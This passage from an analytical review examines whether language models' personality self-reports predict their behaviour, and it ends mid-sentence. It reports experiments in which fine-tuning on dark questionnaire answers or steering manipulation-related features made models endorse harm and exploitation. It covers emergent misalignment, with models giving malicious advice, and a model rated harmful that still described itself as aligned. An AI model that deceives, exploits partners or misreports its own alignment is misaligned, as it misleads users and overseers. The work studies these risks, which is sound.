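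The honesty task gives the best evidence of a more lasting link between self-reports and choices, since most of the link remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. But the average correlation of .53 depends heavily on three models with correlations between .86 and .97. Seven of the other eight had correlations of .15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Anyone relying on a model's self-reports would first have to establish that they predict that model's choices.

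The implicit bias results were stable, but they were the opposite of what the models' self-descriptions predicted. Models tended to say that they would sort words without bias, but then sorted them by stereotype. Reading only their answers would have led to the wrong conclusion about nearly every model.

### Personas that steadied the answers

A persona prompt could in principle provide continuity between separate conversations, because the same text can appear in each. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 30 personas that differed in background, occupation and personality. With these personas, the models' answers became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations.

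The answers still did not predict behavior much better. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09, and the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38. None of the nine models without a reliable link between answers and behavior gained one, and the link weakened in the two models that had one.

However, the characters were not written to differ in sycophancy, and a person's occupation is a poor guide to whether they will give in to someone else's opinion. The link between answers and behavior might be stronger if the personas differed in ruthlessness and had a chance to exploit someone, though the persona text itself could account for most of that link.

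A model's answers can become steadier without becoming more faithful. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays by people whose Big Five profiles were known. The models' questionnaire answers then varied about 15 to 33 percent less, but no fine-tuned model reproduced more than two of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. Chance alone would give one. The best result was three, from a model without the fine-tuning.

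### Traits that show in writing

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues. They wrote prompts that set one Big Five trait at a time to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". Combining these levels with 50 short biographies gave 2,250 prompts. Under each prompt, four large models answered a 300-item questionnaire and separately wrote social media posts. Software that infers personality from text then rated the posts.

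Questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. Flan-PaLM's posts often contained words such as "hate" and "depressed" when prompts called for the most neuroticism, and were full of words such as "happy" and "relaxing" when prompts called for the least. Ye and colleagues' review cites this work as evidence that self-reports can predict what a model does after a prompt has changed its traits.

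The prompt for writing the posts did not include the questionnaire answers, so they can't have influenced the writing. But the adjectives were in the prompt for both tasks. The trait level in the prompt correlated with the ratings at .68 to .82 on average, depending on the model. These figures use a different type of correlation and only the runs that targeted the trait, so they aren't strictly comparable with the .67. Still, someone who had read the prompt could apparently have predicted the posts about as well without the questionnaire. The human figure is a poor benchmark because nobody had told those people to write as if they were extremely anxious.

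Writing style is also easier to predict than a choice in which the character has something to lose. Describing a character as anxious in the prompt directly raises the likelihood of anxious words, which the software looks for. Each prompt produced a set of posts, so small effects on many words could add up to a clear rating. The character also loses nothing by writing a gloomy post, whereas in a negotiation the payoffs, the rules and the other side's likely response may all favor acting out of character, and the model has to work out what its character would do. The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), refers to the style in which models respond, which fairly describes what the posts measure.

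For Machiavellianism, a model's writing style could even be misleading. A skilled manipulator flatters people and sounds considerate, so a model that played one well would write agreeable messages while cheating its partner. Software that scored those messages might rate the model as highly agreeable.

### Correlations that come from the prompt

In the invented example about PsySafe, scores and dangerous behavior correlated at .41 only because the dark prompt raised both. Pooling runs with different prompts can even hide a relation in the opposite direction. Suppose a researcher tests two versions each of a light persona and a dark one, using a five-point questionnaire and equal numbers of runs.

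| Persona | Score | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Light, version 1 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Light, version 2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Dark, version 1 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Dark, version 2 | 5.0 | 50% |

Let $S$ be the score, let $B$ be 1 if the model exploits its partner and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P$ be the persona, light or dark. The covariance, which measures how far the score and the behavior rise and fall together, has two parts:

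$$\text{Cov}(S,B) = \text{E}[\text{Cov}(S,B \mid P)] + \text{Cov}(\text{E}[S \mid P],\ \text{E}[B \mid P])$$

The first part is the relation among runs with the same persona. The version that scores .5 above its persona's average exploits .10 less often than average, and the other version does the reverse, so this part is −.05. The second is the relation between the personas' averages. The dark persona averages 4.5 and exploits in 60 percent of runs, while the light one averages 1.5 and exploits in 20 percent. Each is 1.5 points and .20 away from the overall average, so this part is 1.5 × .20 = .30. The covariance is therefore .25, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

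$$r = \frac{.25}{\sqrt{2.5} \times \sqrt{.40 \times .60}} \approx .32$$

The pooled correlation is positive, but within each persona the version with the higher score exploits less. If a company decided to use a tough negotiator and picked the dark version with the lower score, it would get the more exploitative one.

In the sycophancy experiment, the correlation of .47 between stated intention and behavior seems to have come from which questions the model had seen. It pooled runs with questions about independent judgment and runs with questions about deferring. Kocielnik and colleagues paired each run of one kind with a run of the other kind that used the same model and settings, and found that a bigger change in stated intention did not come with a bigger change in behavior (r = −.02). For risk-taking, the same check gave a correlation of .46, which suggests that the strength of the stated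 intention did carry some information about behavior, at least while the stated intention was still in the model's context.

### Decisions tested on people first

A low correlation between a model's answers and its behavior is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the task measures the trait in people. Yang and colleagues, independent of the team behind the previous two studies, tried to solve this problem with ActTraitBench. They wrote short scenarios in which the respondent picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice. They revised the scenarios over three rounds and kept 11 in which people's decisions matched their Big Five answers to some degree.

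The correlations in people ranged from .21 to .54. The two lowest were for trust (.21) and compassion (.28), the parts of agreeableness most relevant to whether someone will exploit a partner. All the figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers selected scenarios that had worked and did not test the final set on new people.

GPT-5.4 scored each decision and explanation from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait. Its scores closely matched those of four human raters on a sample of 200 responses. Without a persona, 11 of the 14 models scored higher for agreeableness in their self-descriptions than in their decisions. MiniMax M2.5 scored 4.58 in its self-description and 2.51 in its decisions. The averages for human participants were 3.59 and 3.50.

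Across the 14 models, the published averages for self-reported agreeableness and for agreeable decisions correlate at about −.10, though with so few models, a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. If the models that called themselves most agreeable had also made the most agreeable decisions, a developer could have corrected for the gap between the two measures by subtracting the typical exaggeration.

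Yang and colleagues also assigned personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on each trait. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions missed the target by more than self-reports did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by an average of .54 points in its decisions and .31 in its self-reports. Across models, decisions missed by about .59 points on average, whereas a model whose decisions stayed at the midpoint of 3 would have missed by a full point. The personas therefore changed most models' decisions, but less precisely than they changed self-reports. The numerical choices alone may have followed the personas less closely, because the judge also read the explanations, where a model can easily use words that suit its persona.

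The gap between a model's self-reports and its decisions shrank when the model had to write about its persona before deciding. In one procedure, the model named its traits, considered which ones mattered in the situation, and planned a response consistent with them. This reduced the average gap by 21 percent across 13 models. On seven models where the researchers compared methods, a simple reminder of the persona narrowed the gap about four fifths as much as this procedure did, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly widened it.

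This result is useful to a company that wants its agent to stay in character. It also fits the explanation that self-descriptions and choices often agree because of text in the model's context, since the procedure puts a self-description directly before the decision. The method can mislead evaluators, because a model tested this way will look more predictable than it is without the extra step.

### What a test of Machiavellianism would need

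Machiavellianism scores might predict a model's behavior better than Big Five scores do, because several items on Machiavellianism questionnaires concern flattering, lying or cutting corners and so are closer to questions about specific acts. But models learn in training that such conduct is unacceptable, so they may deny it even if they would do it. In these experiments, models also tended to give the approved answer about bias and then act against it.

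The tasks would also have to change, because turning over cards harms nobody and a model that gives in to a user's opinion gains nothing at the user's expense. A suitable test would let the model's side gain by deceiving or exploiting a partner, in a conversation that contained no questionnaire. It would also need many personas of similar ruthlessness, so that the correlation could not come merely from the difference between very ruthless and very kind personas.

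The number of personas matters more than the number of runs when testing whether scores predict behavior. If the true correlation between the two among ruthless personas were .20, a typical figure for a broad trait in people, a researcher would need about 194 different personas for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A correlation of .40 would require about 47. Running each persona many times would measure its rate of exploitation more precisely, but a thousand runs of two personas would still provide only two independent points for comparing scores with behavior.

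## Dark traits induced by fine-tuning and by feature steering

Training language models on dark answers to questionnaires made them endorse more harm and tell somewhat more lies, but it raised all three dark traits by similar amounts. In a related experiment, researchers strengthened patterns of activity inside one model, which then chose more exploitative options. Its answers in a lying task stayed the same, probably because the task could not detect a change. Both methods act on the model itself, so they could in principle produce a tendency that doesn't depend on a persona prompt.

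### Lying and harm in the human sample

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Roshni Lulla and colleagues, begins with a study of 318 adults recruited online, 277 of whom had full data. They filled out the SD3 and an empathy questionnaire, judged 20 moral dilemmas and played several games.

One game, a sender-receiver task, tested whether people would lie for profit. Suppose option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $8, while option B pays the sender $8 and the receiver $5. Only the sender sees these amounts. The receiver reads one message from the sender and then picks an option. If the sender writes that B is better for the receiver, and the receiver believes it, the lie earns the sender an extra $3. Each participant played six rounds as the sender. In three rounds, a lie paid off at the receiver's expense, and in the other three, honesty helped the receiver at little or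 no cost to the sender.

Each moral dilemma was a choice about whether to carry out a harmful act. In half of them, the harm served no greater good, such as testing a deadly drug to cure flu. In the other half, the harm prevented something worse, such as testing the drug when it might cure a fatal disease.

Lulla and colleagues then looked for the measures that best predicted each dark trait. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors by choosing the weights $\beta$ that minimize

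$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is a person's trait score and $x_i$ their results on the other measures. The second term penalizes every weight, so a measure drops out unless it improves the prediction enough to offset its penalty.

| Trait | Weight of harm for a greater good | Weight of lies | Variation predicted in people held out of the analysis |
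|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .13 | 0 | 26% |
| Narcissism | 0 | .09 | −9% |
| Psychopathy | 0 | 0 | 54% |

Lying did not help predict Machiavellianism, but willingness to harm for a greater good did. Low empathy was a stronger predictor, though empathy, like Machiavellianism, was self-reported. Lying's weight of zero means that it added no predictive information beyond the other measures, so Machiavellians may still have lied more than others. The lying score was also noisy because it was based on only three chances to lie.

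Lying did have a small weight for narcissism, but this result is weak. The negative figure in the last column means that the narcissism analysis predicted worse than assigning everyone the average score.

### Training on 36 answers

For the second study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven base models: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B. The Machiavellian training set had 36 examples, made from the 20 items of the Mach-IV and the 16 of the Machiavellian Personality Scale. Each example contained a question about how the model would respond to a statement, followed by the more Machiavellian answer, either strong agreement or strong disagreement. The researchers reworded some items so that half the answers were agreement, which kept the models from simply learning to agree.

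Similar sets covered narcissism (40 items) and psychopathy (64 items, or 44 for the GPT models because 20 broke OpenAI's usage rules). A fourth set combined all three traits. Four "light" sets used the same items with the opposite answers. Each of the 56 resulting models took the tests five times, as did the original models without fine-tuning.

To compare changes on different scales, it helps to divide each difference between averages by the typical spread of the scores. This is Cohen's d:

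$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2}{2}}$$

$M_1$ and $M_0$ are the two averages, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. The values of d below follow from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Untrained models | Machiavellian models | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 Machiavellianism, 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 2.6 |
| Endorsed harm with no greater good | 22.3% | 54.0% | 1.6 |
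| Endorsed harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| Lies out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 0.6 |

Such a small training set had effects well beyond the statements in it. But the change was largest on the SD3, which most resembles the training data, and smallest in the lying task. The SD3 shares no items with the training sets, but some of its items are close in meaning to theirs. For example, the SD3 includes "Most people can be manipulated", and the psychopathy set taught the models to agree that many people are "suckers" who are easily fooled.

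Lulla and colleagues point out that the training data contained no instructions to deceive or harm anyone, but it did contain opinions about lying. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree that honesty is always the best policy and to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. A system prompt also told the models to emulate behavior associated with specific traits, so the experiment did not fully separate training from role-play. The prompt alone can't explain the results, though, because the light models' SD3 scores fell to an average of 1.89 across the three traits, compared with about 2.5 for the untrained models.

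A model that guessed at random would tell 1.5 lies out of 3 and endorse harm half the time. The dark models told between 1.43 and 1.62 lies, and the researchers acknowledge that training on such short answers left the models worse at following instructions, so some of the rise in lying could come from confusion. But guessing can't explain why the models endorsed harm for a greater good more than 70 percent of the time. Random guessing is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the type of training explained 32 percent of the overall variation in lies. The dark models' averages are too close to the untrained models' to account for that much, so the light models presumably lied a good deal less.

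The narcissistic models told the most lies, 1.62 on average. Lulla and colleagues see a parallel with their human sample, in which lying helped predict narcissism. But the gap of 0.19 between the narcissistic and Machiavellian models is no larger than its standard error, even if all 35 runs of each kind count as independent. The parallel does not hold for Machiavellianism, because the Machiavellian models lied more than the untrained ones, while lying did not help predict the trait in people.

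### How specific was the trait?

If the training had induced Machiavellianism in particular, it should have raised that score much more than the scores for narcissism and psychopathy. The SD3 results show little sign of this.

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
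| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic. The Machiavellian set raised psychopathy by 1.70 points, more than it raised Machiavellianism (1.49) and more than the psychopathic set raised psychopathy (1.42). Across the three single-trait sets, the target trait rose by 1.32 points on average and the other two traits by 1.16, or 88 percent as much.

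Some of this spillover is expected because the traits overlap in people too. The training sets also overlap. The narcissism set includes "I find it easy to manipulate people", and the psychopathy set has an item about telling people what they want to hear that is nearly the same as one in the Mach-IV. The models may have learned a narrow lesson about manipulation from all three sets. Alternatively, any sufficiently nasty training set might bring out the same general bad character.

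### A general bad character

Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general, emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health and law. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

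To find out why, the OpenAI team compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activity into many patterns called features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on bad answers behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their original training text. Training on bad answers that a villain is likely to give would then strengthen the villain character, because this makes those answers more likely, and the model would also pick up the villain's other habits.

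The same process could explain the dark-trait results. A villain would give all 36 Machiavellian answers and would also be vain, callous and willing to lie. If so, the questionnaire's exact content matters little, and training on bad medical advice might raise SD3 scores just as well.

There is good evidence that models represent such characters before anyone fine-tunes them. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it writes as a character with some trait and when it writes as one with the opposite trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted a working vector for an "evil" character after only 0.22 percent of one model's original training. Vectors from early in training still changed the behavior of the finished model.

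Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a structure causes the bad behavior to spread. Nadaf compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activity on identical text under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious. Blocking the differing patterns throughout training on bad data cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random patterns had no effect. Adding the differing patterns to the model without that training produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. However, blocking them also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the spread can be stopped on its own.

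Other results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a single bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar test questions were to the training data. The more similar a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −.73 between distance and harm. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlation is for averages of up to 20 questions, from the layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. But they also found that rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

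This account fits the order of effects in the dark-trait experiment, where SD3 scores changed most and lying changed least. But nobody measured the distances there, and the three-item lying score is noisier than a questionnaire score. That noise also lowers d.

The misaligned persona may not be consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad data. For 97 percent of the questions, the version trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. Yet when it had to say whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI, it chose the aligned one every time. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice almost always chose the misaligned one. A model can thus behave much worse while still describing itself as aligned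 on one measure, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to detect such a change.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses the answer scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave GPT-4o a Big Five questionnaire while it played 100 characters. It chose the most extreme options 29.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 60.4 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 27.1 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Lulla and colleagues trained their models only on extreme answers, so those models may also have come to favor extreme options. This alone would not have made them look Machiavellian, because they averaged slightly below the midpoint of 3 before fine-tuning, but it could have enlarged a shift that had another cause.

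A control group would help choose between these accounts. Researchers could train the same models on 36 extreme answers that are cruel but not manipulative, and separately on 36 extreme answers about something harmless, such as food. If the cruel answers raised Machiavellianism as much as the Mach-IV items did, that would support the general account. If the answers about food also raised it, the increase would come from the training format.

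### Steering with features

Fine-tuning shows that a model has changed but not which part of it is responsible. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla intervened on particular features in Llama 3.3 70B. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some point and $v$ is the direction that corresponds to a feature, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive weight $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The model's permanent weights stay the same.

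Berg and Lulla chose features in two ways. For the contrast method, they had the model respond to each of 140 questionnaire items in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They picked the three features that best separated the two sets, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Short answers such as "I strongly agree", like those in the fine-tuning study, had produced no useful contrast. For the label method, they searched the features' descriptions for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic". The two methods selected no features in common.

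The main test of behavior used 12 short scenarios about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity. The prompt told the model it was taking a personality questionnaire, and the model rated each scenario from 1 to 5, with higher ratings meaning darker choices.

| Condition | Scenarios, 1 to 5 | SD3, 1 to 5 | Harm, no greater good | Harm, greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
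| Contrast features, weight 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast features, weight 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, weight −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features, weight 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

Steering with the contrast features made the model more willing to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage (from 2.0 to 4.0) and to let a profitable misunderstanding stand (from 2.0 to 3.6). The label features raised the SD3 score without making the scenario ratings darker. Berg and Lulla conclude that features found by contrast change a model's behavior, while features found by label change only its self-reports.

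The dilemmas complicate this conclusion. Label features raised the endorsement of harm about as much as contrast features did, so their effect was not limited to self-reports. Weakening the contrast features also raised it, though this should have made the model kinder, so the dilemma scores may be sensitive to any disturbance.

The comparison also favored the contrast features, because Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the weight for them by trying several combinations on the SD3 and the same 12 scenarios, then used these settings for the label features too. The same weight may not affect both sets equally, since *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that some features need much more strength than others to change a model's behavior. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that some features mainly respond to the input while others affect the output. A feature labeled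 "narcissistic" may therefore be active when the model reads about narcissists but have little influence on its decisions.

The results also do not establish that the three contrast features reinforce one another. Berg and Lulla write that the combined effect on the scenarios exceeded the sum of the separate effects, but the separate increases of .19, .34 and .32 add up to .85, which is more than the combined increase of .77.

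### Why d = 10.62 is not a giant effect

The contrast features changed responses to the scenarios by .77 points on a five-point scale, which gave a d of 10.62. In research on people, a d of 0.87 already corresponds to a correlation of about .40, which is large for psychology. The d here is so high because Berg and Lulla divided the change by the spread among five nearly identical runs.

Here $s$ reflects how much one model's answers vary when it retakes the same test, whereas in a human study it reflects how much people differ from one another. The unsteered runs had a standard deviation of .05. With 12 scenarios, two runs totaling 16 points and three totaling 17 would give that value, a difference of one point on one scenario.

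The SD3 shows how much the choice of $s$ matters, because human norms exist for it. Steering with the contrast features raised the score by .75 points, for a reported d of 10.09. Standard deviations among people are about .6 on each of the three scales, so the same change measured against human differences would be roughly

$$\frac{.75}{.62} \approx 1.2$$

That is still a substantial effect, but an ordinary one for an intervention designed to change the answers.

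Researchers can make d as large as they like by reducing the randomness of a model's answers. The Machiavellian prompt produced a d of 106.89 on the scenarios, partly because all five runs gave nearly the same result. If the unsteered runs had been identical too, $s$ would have been zero and d undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports 12 effects above 4.0 at low temperature settings, the largest being 21.6. No effect in Many Labs, a large project that repeated psychology experiments on people, was above 2.0.

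A very large d can also make a small change look dramatic. Berg and Lulla describe the steered model's ability to read emotions as mostly intact because its score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50, but the same formula gives that drop a d of about −10, nearly as large as the effect on the scenarios.

The small p-values call for similar caution. Repeating the experiment at a lower temperature gave similar results, but as in the ultimatum game experiment, many runs of one model don't show how other models would behave. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against counting such runs as separate participants. The fine-tuning study also counts them this way, with more than 300 runs from only seven base models. Its d values reflect differences between those models as well as randomness, so they can't be compared with the steering study's.

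### Two different results on lying

Fine-tuned models lied more in the sender-receiver task, but steering did not change Llama's answers. Neither did the Machiavellian prompt, even though it pushed the SD3 score close to its maximum. In Hagendorff's study, however, GPT-4 misled people much more often after a Machiavellian passage. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has suppressed deception in models more thoroughly than exploitation.

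Their own checks point to a simpler explanation, that the model favored option B regardless of the payoffs. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, it still recommended B. In rounds where the swap changed which option was better for the receiver, both an honest sender and one who consistently lied for profit would have switched to A. A model that always recommends B will lie in some rounds and tell the truth in others, depending only on where the experimenters put the better option, so its answers reveal little about its willingness to deceive. When the model could explain itself, it sometimes wrote that an outcome was better for it even though both options paid it the same.

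Two of the 12 scenarios, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, also tested deception. Both stayed at the lowest rating of 1 when the researchers steered the model with the contrast features. This is better evidence that steering did not affect lying, but it comes from only two items, and exploitation and deception are hard to separate. For example, letting a profitable misunderstanding stand counts as exploitation in this test, though it also leaves someone with a false belief.

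The Machiavellian prompt must have raised the model's ratings on the two deception items, which were 1 without it. The average across all twelve items was 4.83, so even if the other ten were all rated 5, these two must have averaged at least about 4. The model therefore rated deceptive conduct as acceptable under this prompt, and its constant answers in the sender-receiver task are a poor guide to how it would treat a car buyer.

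Several other differences between the studies could have contributed.

| | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, with pooled results | Llama 3.3 70B only |
| Source of the change | Extreme answers, some about lying | Three features linked to manipulation and rule-breaking |
| Prompt | Emulate traits | Answer a personality questionnaire |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lies | From 1.03 to between 1.43 and 1.62 out of 3 | No change |

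The two results may not conflict. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the seven fine-tuned models, but Lulla and colleagues report only pooled results. The average would still rise by .40 if Llama told no more lies after Machiavellian training and the other six models each told .47 more. Separate results for Llama would show whether the method or the choice of models explains the difference.

A low temperature could hide a small effect of steering. With two possible answers, if the odds of the preferred one are $o$ at a temperature of 1, they become $o^{1/T}$ at a temperature of $T$. Suppose steering lowered Llama's probability of sending one message from 99 to 90 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1, and the model would still send that message about 99 percent of the time. Five runs of six rounds would probably show no change. But the Machiavellian prompt had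 such strong effects elsewhere that temperature probably isn't the whole explanation.

### No partner and no next round

Both studies measured models only by single written choices: a rating, a yes or no to harm, or one of two messages. The human participants had also played interactive games, including FlipIt, in which an attacker and a computerized defender compete for hidden resources and lose points for every attempt to seize them. Lulla and colleagues dropped these games for the models because the games depend on feedback from one move to the next, which a single question can't reproduce. They also noted that the games had predicted dark traits in people less well.

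In the sender-receiver task, no receiver acted on a model's message, and no later round gave the model a reason to earn trust. A model that would tell the truth nine times to profit from a lie in the tenth message could therefore appear honest on this test. Language models can play games with feedback, however, as Yadav and colleagues showed in bargaining experiments of up to five rounds.

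## Personality prompts in agents that act over many steps

When a prompt describes AI agents as cold and selfish, they can stop closing deals altogether, but the same description has little clear effect on how well they write code together. In a set of simple games played without any persona, one model broke about 3 in 10 of its promises and another broke nearly 7 in 10. A valid dark-trait score should predict some of these differences, but no published study seems to have measured such a score first and then tested it against an agent's later behavior.

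### Antagonistic teams

Among the prompts that have been well tested in this setting, the closest to a dark persona is one for low agreeableness. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) used such a prompt to describe every agent in a team as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Selfishness and distrust are also part of Machiavellianism, but the prompt leaves out deceit, flattery and planning. Comparison teams had either no personality prompt or a highly agreeable one.

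The agents ran on four models and did three kinds of work. In coding, three agents planned and wrote a computer game in up to five rounds. In research, five agents developed an idea for a new study through open discussion. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller exchanged offers for a consumer product. A language model counted the milestones that each coding or research team reached.

| | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Deals reached |
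|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

The first figure in each pair is for agents without a personality prompt, and the second is for disagreeable ones.

The prompt made the agents more contrary, but not always hostile. In coding, disagreements by Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3 rose from at most 3 percent of the acts counted in their messages to about half. DeepSeek mostly made more suggestions and acknowledged its teammates less. The researchers counted hostile language only in coding, where it rose from 12 to 43 percent of message segments for Claude and from 0 to 35 percent for Grok-3. It barely changed for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o used none. One Claude agent called a teammate an "incompetent fool", but Claude's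 teams reached as many milestones as they did without the prompt.

Keluskar and colleagues argue that rudeness between agents harms coding less than research, because a program has to follow the rules of its language however the agents treat one another, whereas a research idea depends on the discussion that produces it. This is plausible, but the coding results are too noisy to establish it. Only Grok-3's drop in coding was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's margin of error runs from a gain of about a third of a standard deviation to a loss of almost one and a half. Grok-3 also lost nearly as much in coding (24 percent) as in research (30 percent).

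Ratings of the code's quality did not fall either, but they had little room to fall because GPT-4o's code already averaged 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 without a personality prompt.

### The trait in milder words

Words such as "harsh" and "unkind" might affect an agent's behavior for reasons that have little to do with the trait. Keluskar and colleagues therefore wrote a neutral version of the prompt, which described the agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. If the loaded words had caused the drop in performance, performance should have recovered with this version.

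| | No personality | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording | Share of the drop that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, research milestones | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 23% |
| Grok-3, research milestones | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 89% |
| DeepSeek, research milestones | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, deals | 37% | 1% | 16% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, deals | 18% | 0% | 7% | 61% |
| Claude, deals | 31% | 0% | 10% | 68% |

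GPT-4o's research mostly recovered, while Grok-3's and DeepSeek's hardly did. In all three models that had been closing deals, more than half of the drop in deals remained. The agents' messages changed more uniformly. In coding, the three models with published figures rarely or never disagreed under the neutral prompt.

However, the neutral prompt changed more than the tone. A candid person who is skeptical of consensus isn't necessarily selfish, so the part of the effect that disappeared may have come from selfishness rather than the rude adjectives. A prompt for someone selfish but polite would help separate the two and would also be closer to Machiavellianism.

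### Bargainers who never accept

The paper gives two figures for how often Claude reached a deal without a personality prompt. The overview gives 40 percent, while the detailed results give 31 percent, with a margin of error from 22 to 40 percent. The lower figure is probably right, since it fits that margin and the text repeats it, and the 40 may be the upper limit copied by mistake. Claude's deal rate fell to zero from either baseline, but the baseline affects how much agreeableness appears to help. Highly agreeable Claude agents reached deals 60 percent of the time, which is nearly double 31 percent but only one and a half times 40 percent.

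A disagreeable agent, which is told to be "very uncooperative", might just be obeying an instruction to refuse. To check this, Keluskar and colleagues told other agents to keep making offers but never accept one, and recorded how often each kind of agent moved from its opening offer. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved in 90 percent of runs, compared with 63 percent for those told never to accept. Disagreeable DeepSeek agents moved less often than those told never to accept, in 47 percent of runs compared with 87 percent. Disagreeable Claude agents moved in 36 percent of runs, and those told never to accept never moved. The personality prompt therefore had a different effect from the instruction never to accept, though its effect on bargaining varied by model.

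Agents prompted to be disagreeable almost never closed a deal, whereas a shrewd, selfish trader should accept any price that beats walking away. In the Ten-Dollar Game, by contrast, people who scored high on Machiavellianism won the most money because they kept getting into deals. In the agents' negotiations, both sides had the same personality, so no disagreeable agent ever met a trusting partner it could exploit.

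In a small follow-up, one disagreeable agent was placed in an otherwise ordinary team. With GPT-4o, research teams reached 9.7 milestones when that agent came first in the team's order and 4.2 when it came second. In coding, a single disagreeable Grok-3 agent in second place lowered the average to 7.1, compared with 10.9 when every agent was disagreeable. Some of these differences may be noise, but a company has little reason to assume from them that one disagreeable agent among many will do little harm.

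### Dark profiles in adventure games

Researchers can also impose a trait without describing it in a prompt. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, worked with agents that learn by trial and error to play text adventure games. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses a command such as "open window", and earns points for progress. It learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in situation $s$. The researchers adjusted that value:

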